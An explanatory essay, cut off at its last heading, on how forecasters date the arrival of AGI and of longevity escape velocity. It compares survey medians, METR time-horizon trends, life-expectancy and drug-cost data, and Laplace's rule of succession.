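# Forecasting when technological milestones will arrive, and which of two will come first: AI capability and biomedical progress

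## What a forecast of a date says, and the two milestones compared here

Technological forecasting means estimating whether and when a new technical achievement will happen. Forecasters call the achievement a milestone if it comes with a test that lets anyone tell whether and when it happened. The written test is called the resolution criterion. For example, "A computer will beat the world chess champion in a match before 2000" has a resolution criterion, which IBM's Deep Blue met in 1997. A forecast without one, such as "Machines will soon think", can't be shown right or wrong.

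Two milestones have attracted many forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Longevity escape velocity (LEV) is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Nobody has reached either beyond dispute, and informed estimates for both range from a few years to more than a century away. Some people who hope for LEV expect AGI to bring it about.

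### A distribution over years

A complete date forecast is a probability distribution that covers each year and the possibility that the milestone never happens. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. A forecaster who gives "never" a probability above 50% has no median date.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI specialists how likely AGI is before 2100, and when it will come if it does come before then. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. On the condition that it comes before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these three figures by 80% gives the chance of AGI by that year without the condition.

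| Year | Chance AGI has come, if it comes before 2100 | Chance AGI has come | Survival function | Hazard rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 80% | 1.7% a year |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 2.6% a year |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 40% | 2.7% a year |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 2.0% a year |

The products are approximate, because the median of one answer times the median of another need not match any single expert's view, but they are accurate enough to use here. The chance that AGI has arrived passes 50% at about 2057, so that is the median date without the proviso. An 80% interval runs from the date by which the chance reaches 10% to the date by which it reaches 90%. Here it starts around 2032 and has no end in this century, because the total probability reaches only 80%.

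The survival function is the probability that the milestone has not happened by a given date. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the milestone happens, given that it has not happened yet. If survival falls from S₀ to S₁ over n years, the average hazard is 1 − (S₁/S₀)^(1/n). Survival falls from 60% to 40% between 2050 and 2065, so the average hazard is 1 − (40/60)^(1/15), or 2.7% a year. The lower figure after 2065 makes sense because if AGI has not come by then, the delay is a sign that the problem is harder than it looked.

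"Median 2050" and "median 2050 if it happens before 2100" are different claims, about seven years apart in this case. The gap widens as the chance of AGI before 2100 falls. If the experts had put that chance at only 50% and given the same answers to the second question, the plain median would have been 2100. The table also shows why a median can move later without anyone changing their mind. A forecaster who holds these numbers and reaches 2050 without AGI would rescale the remaining 60% to 100%, which puts the new median near 2080.

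The mean does not work as a summary of forecast dates like these, because a few extreme answers can dominate it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance that machines can do every human task better and more cheaply. Their median answer was 50 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 457,000. Adamczewski also advises against publishing the median alone and recommends giving two dates, such as those by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%.

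That advice matters more for forecasts of LEV than for most, because the median alone doesn't show how widely the forecasts are spread. On Metaculus, a public site that pools volunteers' forecasts, one copy of the question *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* has 137 forecasters and a median of May 2060. The lower quartile is 2039, 21 years before the median, and the upper quartile is 2189, 129 years after it. 17.4% of the probability lies beyond 2499.

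Some forecasts also depend on conditions that are easier to miss than a cut-off year. Respondents to the 2023 survey were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, gives dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects a war, a shortage of money or a deliberate slowdown has to move such dates later before comparing them with an unconditional forecast.

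### What counts as AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI in use, which do not all describe the same event.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Every task includes physical ones, so a machine that cannot wire a house would not qualify, however well it reasons. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the milestone can be reached before anyone uses the machines.

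The definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel leaves out physical work and requires the system to be on commercial sale. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The question is settled by whether more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so it is strictly a forecast of a future vote.

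A third approach scores AI systems the way psychologists score people. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others that divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI. A system could meet that standard without ever having done a job. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

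Small changes in wording can move a forecast date by decades. Grace and colleagues got a pooled median of 2047 when they asked about automating every task, but 2116 when they asked about automating every occupation, which is hard to distinguish from automating every task. They do not know why the answers differ. Questions on forecasting sites must eventually be settled, so they need concrete tests, which are usually narrower than the ideas behind them. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the sites' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. The bias may not always run in that direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the Metaculus definition too strict, because it requires robotics, and also too lax, because it requires neither long projects nor original scientific insight.

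A claim that AGI has arrived can't be checked without a definition of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang had offered a working definition of AGI as an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An AI that meets Huang's definition might therefore not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's.

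### The argument for longevity escape velocity

The idea of LEV comes from Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical gerontologist. He regards ageing as a build-up of molecular and cellular damage that the body tolerates until there is too much of it. He proposes repairing the damage periodically without changing the metabolism that causes it.

De Grey's *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006) sets out the first step. If doctors can remove about half of each kind of damage, and they treat people with roughly 25 years left to live, the patients become biologically 15 to 20 years younger. They then age at about half the old rate, so they return to their pre-treatment biological age about 30 years after treatment began.

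Repeating the same treatment would not hold off ageing for long. *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (de Grey, 2007) gives the example of a 60-year-old with 60 years of "easy" damage, which the therapy can remove, and 60 years of "difficult" damage, which it cannot. The therapy makes the patient biologically 20 years younger. At 80, the patient is biologically 60 again, but now has 20 years of easy damage and 80 of difficult damage. A second treatment might gain the patient ten years, and a third fewer.

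The escape depends on researchers improving the therapy in the meantime. A two-year-old mouse whose remaining year of life is trebled needs a much better therapy within two years, and will not get one. A person treated at 60 has 20 years or more to wait, which is a long time for improving a technology that already works. If the second-generation therapy can repair enough of the difficult damage, it gives researchers time to develop a third, and so on without limit. The first therapy therefore only has to last until the next one arrives. De Grey estimated that the irreparable damage would have to halve about every 40 years, and more slowly after that. Only the average pace matters, because a period of fast progress can make up for a slow one later.

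The argument depends on steady improvement after the first success. De Grey's evidence is the history of aviation, where centuries of failure preceded the Wright brothers and progress then came at an even pace, with Lindbergh's Atlantic crossing after 24 years, the first jet airliner 22 years later, and Concorde 20 years after that. Aviation had an advantage, though, because engineers could fly a new aircraft as soon as they had built it. Doctors who want to know whether a therapy gives a 60-year-old another 30 years must either wait or trust some earlier sign. Researchers could use those 30 years to improve the therapy, but they would have to do so before they knew its full effect. Forecasters seem to share this doubt. On Metaculus, 69 of them gave a pooled answer of 43% to the question *Will longevity escape velocity follow the development of effective life extending therapies?*

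De Grey's LEV concerns people who receive the treatments. The Metaculus question concerns a country whose life expectancy rises by at least one year per year, which requires a large part of the population to receive them. A later copy of the page, Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021), gives a median of May 2054. The same page gives June 2062 for a related question, about lifespans that lengthen by more than 0.75 years per year, which ought to be easier and so happen sooner. Different people answered the two questions, and the criteria may differ in detail, but an eight-year gap in the wrong direction is a reason not to treat either median as precise.

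Radical life extension, meaning treatment that lengthens healthy life by decades, is a simpler milestone than LEV because it does not depend on later treatments. The Metaculus question *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* specifies both a deadline and a size, a gain of 25 years or more in the average lifespan. Its 99 forecasters put the probability at 52%. That target is close to de Grey's first step and does not require the second.

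### Stages, and the trouble with confirming LEV

Neither milestone happens all at once. Each passes through stages that can lie decades apart.

| Stage | AI that does cognitive work | Medicine against ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in the laboratory | The developer's own tests show the ability | Old mice live longer after treatment |
| Shown in real work or in people | Firms hand whole jobs to the system | A trial finds the benefit in human patients |
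| Approved | The developer, and the law where it applies, allow release | A regulator licenses the treatment |
| Widely available | Ordinary customers can afford the service | A large share of older people receive the treatment |

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between an AI capability existing, being deployed, and affecting society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Past delays between these stages are only a loose guide to future ones. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A treatment for ageing cannot spread like software. In 2006, de Grey estimated that success in mice would take about a decade with enough money, and guessed that success in people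 would take a couple of decades more.

A forecast that does not name its stage can therefore distort any comparison. HLMI belongs in the first row because it requires only that the technology be feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI belongs near the last because the system must be on sale at a tolerable price. Metaculus's LEV falls beyond the last row because it must show up in national mortality statistics. Comparing HLMI with that version of LEV gives AI a head start at least as long as the time a treatment takes to get from mouse experiments to the clinic. Readers may then mistake that head start for a difference in how fast the two sciences are progressing.

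Nobody can recognise LEV when it begins. One good therapy could cut death rates and raise a country's life expectancy by more than a year in a single year, after which the figure would level off. On a play-money prediction market, under *Will one person currently alive reach longevity escape velocity?*, one user asked whether a single year would count and another asked how long the person would have to keep it up. Metaculus's question requires a "sustained" rise, so it can only be answered some years after LEV begins. The wait is even longer for individuals. In de Grey's illustration, the first human therapies arrive in 2031 and the patients return for better ones in 2051. If LEV began in 2031, the first real evidence for it would appear 20 years later, when the second treatment worked or failed. Anyone who forecasts LEV therefore has to choose between predicting when it starts and predicting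 when others can agree that it has started.

### Three ways of dating a milestone

Grace and colleagues say that there are no established methods for making such judgements well, so people must combine several noisy methods. Forecasters rely mainly on three. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series forward until it reaches the level taken to mark the milestone. Base-rate forecasting uses how often or how fast past cases of the same kind, called a reference class, came about. The third method pools the opinions of people who know the field or have a record of forecasting well.

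Forecasters disagree about what can serve as evidence for an event without precedent. Those who extrapolate trends trust the measurements, but must assume that the trend will continue and that the measurements capture the milestone itself. Those who start from base rates distrust the sense that this case is special, because people whose forecasts failed had it too. Those who rely on experts argue that understanding the mechanism must help in predicting the event, although no expert has a record of predicting AGI or LEV correctly.

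De Grey is unusually frank in siding with the experts. He argued in 2006 that history cannot be used to date the first success against ageing, because inventors have varied so much in how long before succeeding they became confident that they would. He concluded that those who know most should offer estimates, however speculative, and state their uncertainty. He estimated a 50% chance of first-generation therapies within about 25 years, provided that funding came soon. Yet for everything after that first success, he relies on the history of aircraft, computers and the control of infectious disease. A critic who prefers base rates would ask why history is a good guide to later progress but no guide to the first success. De Grey's answer is that small improvements are easier to foresee than breakthroughs.

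## Extending a measured trend

Trend extrapolation needs a quantity measured in the same way for many years. Forecasters who use it prefer such data to expert opinion, because experts may copy one another or have a stake in the answer. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the example of US nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. An extrapolation can be as far off, but a forecaster can first test the same procedure on old data to see how often it missed and by how much.

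### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue. Ten years later he changed the doubling time to two years, and that version of the trend held for decades. The correction was large, since over two decades doubling every year gives a millionfold increase and doubling every two years gives a thousandfold one.

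Researchers now apply the name "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The cost after t years is p₀e^(μt), where p₀ is the starting cost and μ, the yearly rate of change, is negative. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell by about 40% a year, solar modules by about 10% and American milk by about 2%.

Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, each doubling of a manufacturer's cumulative production cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, the 2,000th aircraft costs 80% as much as the 1,000th, whether the factory took one year or ten to build the next thousand.

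Past data seldom show whether cost falls with time, as in Moore's law, or with cumulative production, as in Wright's law. When production grows at a steady rate, cumulative production also doubles at regular intervals, so both laws predict the same fall in cost. In the tests in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws' forecasts mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The predictions differ when effort changes. If spending on AI fell by half, a forecaster using Moore's law would expect progress to continue at the old pace, while one using Wright's law would expect it to slow.

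### A random walk with drift

The obvious way to extend a trend is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that shocks last. In their model,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A bad year raises the starting point for every later year. To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest cost and continue at the average rate of the last m years.

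Leaving aside a correction for small samples, the expected squared error of such a forecast is K² × (τ + τ²/m). The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year of projection. With five years of past changes, the sum in brackets is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. Using 16 years of past changes cuts the 20-year figure to 45. No amount of data could bring it below 20, because the error from future shocks would remain.

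Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date and comparing the result with what happened next. They gathered cost series for 66 technologies, from DNA sequencing to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected because good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out less often than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond added one number for this correlation, the same for all technologies, and the revised formula fitted well at almost every horizon.

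The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which nobody could have done at the time. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Even among the 53 they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

They then asked when solar modules would become cheaper than a rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost was not falling on average. Solar's log cost was falling by 0.10 a year. At that rate, closing the threefold gap takes ln 3 / 0.10, or 11 years, so the odds are even in 2024. The spread around that date depends on the size of the yearly shocks (K = 0.15) and the number of past yearly changes (33). If the rival's cost stays exactly constant, the formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018,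 50% in 2024 and 78% in 2033. Even with a long and fairly regular series, the range of plausible crossing dates spans well over a decade.

The tests cover only costs. Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth trend in solar energy production and found that solar could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027, though they warned that they had no good error estimates for this forecast. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. So one measure of a technology can continue on its trend while another departs from its own.

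### The time horizon of AI models

AI capability has no natural unit such as dollars per watt. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed one, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

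METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. For some tasks, it estimates the length instead. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty by human working time, and the AI usually finishes sooner. Success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so the horizon doesn't imply even odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results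 on the rest.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The article also provides a small test of extending that trend. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

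In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a new version of the chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the horizon reached the top of Cotra's range a month before the forecast's deadline, although on a different set of tasks.

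The same arithmetic gives dates for longer tasks. The table starts from 16-hour tasks in May 2026 and uses two doubling times, the long-run one of seven months and a recent one of four. A work-month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times 16 hours, so reaching it takes log₂ 10.4, or about 3.4, doublings.

| Task length at 50% success | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
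|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Working life (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

The trend therefore reaches a work-month between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028. If it starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it gets there in the spring of 2027. People who trust the trend worry little about where to set the threshold for AGI because, as the last row shows, a working life is 480 times as long as a work-month but arrives only three years later at the faster rate.

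The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a second series that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in ECI goes with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling every four months. Forecasters use the rule to estimate horizons that METR's tasks are too short to measure. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours applied it to Anthropic's version of the index and estimated horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. But the rule comes from models that METR could measure, so applying it to stronger models is already an extrapolation, even before forecasting future progress.

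It is also somewhat unclear which part of the series to extend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust.

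### How far the AI trend can be trusted

The yearly rate of growth matters more than the exact starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts the trend by about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

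The data are weakest for long tasks, because METR has few of them and often has to guess how long they would take people. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, its score puts almost no upper limit on estimates of its ability. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, which is more than it would take to get from 16 hours to a work-month.

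A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model's time horizon could therefore double almost four times over that range with little improvement in the model. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling of task length. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like a thermometer's. For example, under the rule that links the ECI to time horizons, the same progress is a straight line in ECI points and an exponential curve in hours, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" partly depends on the choice of measure.

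The shape of the curve matters most for distant milestones. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-month after 12 months instead of 14, a small difference. But infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in 2029. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than an accelerating curve of this kind. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. That is a weak reason for ruling out a later slowdown, since, as METR points out, the early part of such a curve looks exponential.

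Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success rate. An assistant that fails half the time is of little use for work that has to be right, and nobody has measured horizons at 95% or 99%. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. If METR is right, requiring a higher success rate delays the milestone but doesn't change how fast the horizon grows. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. Reaching a work-month from there would take 5.4 doublings, or 22 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower.

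Records of real work give less support to that answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing a curve like METR's through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that pace it would take some 14 years to reach a work-month. Two points are too few for a serious forecast, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks measured. Still, Naam also gets about 16 minutes after making his own adjustments to OpenAI's data, and he gives about nine minutes for Google. The agents seem to have learned to do many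 long tasks while still failing at some short ones.

Naam concludes that the charts don't accurately describe real work. At 80% success, horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete. If both horizons doubled every four months, real work would be only 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam's evidence that the real-work horizon is growing more slowly is a bigger problem for the forecast, because the delay would then keep getting longer.

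The tasks explain part of the gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or competing against anyone else, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. For its November update, METR tried some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program can mark the answers, but they have no program that can mark research ideas.

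None of these measures covers all the work AGI would have to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and HLMI also includes physical work. A forecaster who uses the table to date AGI or HLMI has to assume that other abilities will lag only modestly behind software skills. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. The trend is good evidence that, before the end of the decade, AI will succeed at least half the time on month-long software tasks with checkable results. The early date it gives for AGI depends on judgement improving as coding has.

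### Life expectancy and the line that never arrives

The data on human survival go back much further. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel tracked the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year from 1840. The record rose almost linearly, by roughly three months per year, from about 45 years in Sweden to about 85 in Japan. Experts repeatedly named a limit that the record then passed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a maximum of 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already exceeded it.

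Extrapolating the straight line in record life expectancy gave better forecasts than the experts did, but the line never reaches LEV. AGI, on the measures above, is a level that a rising trend can cross, whereas LEV requires life expectancy to rise by one year per year, and a straight line has a constant slope. If the record had kept rising by 0.25 years per year, it would have reached 100 around 2060 without bringing LEV any closer.

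LEV requires a large, sustained fall in death rates. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Halving death rates at all adult ages would therefore give each adult the risk of someone eight years younger and add about eight years to life expectancy. On this rough arithmetic, raising life expectancy by 0.25 years per year requires death rates to fall by about 2% a year. Raising it by one year per year requires a fall of about 8% a year, which would cancel the increase in risk from growing a year older.

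However, *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990. It used data from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as Hong Kong and the United States. The paper defines "radical life extension" as a rise in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year, a much lower bar than treatment that adds decades of healthy life. It concludes that the share of people who live to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

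Life expectancy for a single year combines the death rates of people of all ages in that year, so it does not describe any actual generation. *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains* (2025), by José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas, follows generations instead. In 23 rich countries, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each year of birth from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gains were 37% to 52% smaller, depending on which of six methods was used, and no generation was forecast to live to 100 on average.

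More than half of that slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five. Rich countries had already prevented most of these deaths, so there was little left to gain. This explains why falling child mortality could not sustain the earlier trend, but it is weak evidence about treatments for 70-year-olds. The study is better evidence against reaching LEV with more of the same medicine than against reaching it at all.

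### The rising cost of new drugs

A forecaster can also look at the productivity of drug research. Jack Scannell and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. The number fell about 80-fold in total, even though chemistry, genetics and computing had improved greatly.

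Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes. A new drug has to compete with effective older drugs, many of which are now cheap. Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety failure and seldom relax the rules. Companies also added staff and spending out of habit, and relied too heavily on laboratory methods that test huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target.

If Eroom's law continued, the research budget would have to grow by 8% a year just to keep the number of new drugs constant. That would make it harder to carry out a plan that needs several new therapies, each followed by better versions. But the law is based only on the number of drugs, not their benefits, so a treatment that added ten years of life would count the same as another blood-pressure pill. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that the decline had stopped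 around 2010 and that efficiency had risen somewhat since then, so a forecast made in 2010 by extending the previous 60 years of decline would have been wrong almost immediately.

### When the milestone needs a break in the trend

People who expect longevity escape velocity (LEV) answer that none of these series measures progress in repairing the damage of ageing. Life expectancy rose because of clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and better care for heart disease, none of which repairs that damage, so the past rise can't show how well repair would work. De Grey compares this with aviation, arguing that the failures before the first flight gave no indication of how fast aircraft would improve after it.

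This answer is correct, and Olshansky and colleagues allow for it by making an exception for treatments that slow ageing. But it only removes evidence against LEV and supplies none in favour. Someone could use it to dismiss the life-expectancy data whether they predicted a break in the trend in 2035 or in 2135. De Grey does say how fast therapies would have to improve after the first success, but until a successful therapy exists, nobody can measure whether they are improving at that rate.

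Extrapolation is still useful for a milestone of this kind. If the trend continues without a break, LEV never arrives, so a forecaster's probability of LEV by a given year can't be higher than the probability that a break has happened by then. Extrapolation also shows how big the break must be, since death rates would have to fall about four times as fast as they did over the historical record. A drug that cut death rates by a quarter at every adult age would be a major advance, but it would add only about three years to life expectancy. Life expectancy would then go back to rising at its old rate unless something else followed.

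Extrapolation becomes useful again after a break in the trend, once there is new progress to measure. If a repair therapy worked in people, researchers could record how much damage each new version removed and how long the next one took to develop. But Farmer and Lafond's formula shows that the first few points would reveal little. With five years of data, error in the estimated drift adds as much variance to a forecast five years ahead as all future shocks do, and four times as much to one 20 years ahead.

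The AI forecast also depends on a break in the trend if good judgement turns out to need a different kind of training from the one that improved coding. It depends on a break less than the biomedical forecast does, because AI models already do part of the work that AGI would do, and METR can measure how that part is growing, while no existing treatment does for people what de Grey's first therapy would have to do. Forecasters in either field have to estimate the chance of a break from evidence outside the measured trend, such as how often other technologies have had one.

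## Starting from base rates

When a trend can't show whether a break is coming, a forecaster can ask how often similar events have happened before. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this in 1979 for predictions of all kinds, and Kahneman later called it the outside view. The inside view is the estimate people reach by thinking through the plan and obstacles in the specific case.

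Kahneman's own example is a team he belonged to in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members estimated that they would need another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own much shorter estimate. The team finished eight years later.

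Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, records how far each one overran, and corrects the new estimate accordingly. In 2004 he helped write guidance for the British government that rail planners should add 40% to their cost estimate for even odds of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

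Base rates account for delays that planners don't foresee, because the record of finished projects includes every delay, whatever its cause. They work best when there are many similar cases, as with railways. Nobody has yet achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) or longevity escape velocity (LEV), so forecasters must either work from the failures so far or use cases from other fields.

### Laplace's rule

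The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of an event from its record alone. Suppose the chance of success, p, is the same every year but unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start.

For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years also fail, given that n years have failed already, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within the next m years is therefore

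m / (n + m + 1).

It reaches 50% when m equals n + 1, so the median wait is about as long as the time already spent.

The answer depends on when the count begins. Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For research on ageing, the count could start in 1903, when the biologist Élie Metchnikoff coined the word "gerontology", or in 2004, when de Grey published an article on longevity escape velocity.

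| Milestone and starting year | Years without success by 2026 | Chance within 20 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, from 1956 | 70 | 20/91 = 22% | 2097 |
| Control of ageing, from 1903 | 123 | 20/144 = 14% | 2150 |
| Control of ageing, from 2004 | 22 | 20/43 = 47% | 2049 |

The rule puts AGI first if ageing research began in 1903, but control of ageing first if it began in 2004. Both years are reasonable, since Metchnikoff wanted to prolong life, but hardly anyone was working on repairing the damage of ageing before de Grey. The start date for AI is also open to choice. If serious work on AGI began with the success of deep learning in 2012, the chance of AGI within 20 years is 57%. The rule favours whichever field has the shorter history of failure, so a field founded today would have a 95% chance of success by 2046.

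### Davidson's repair

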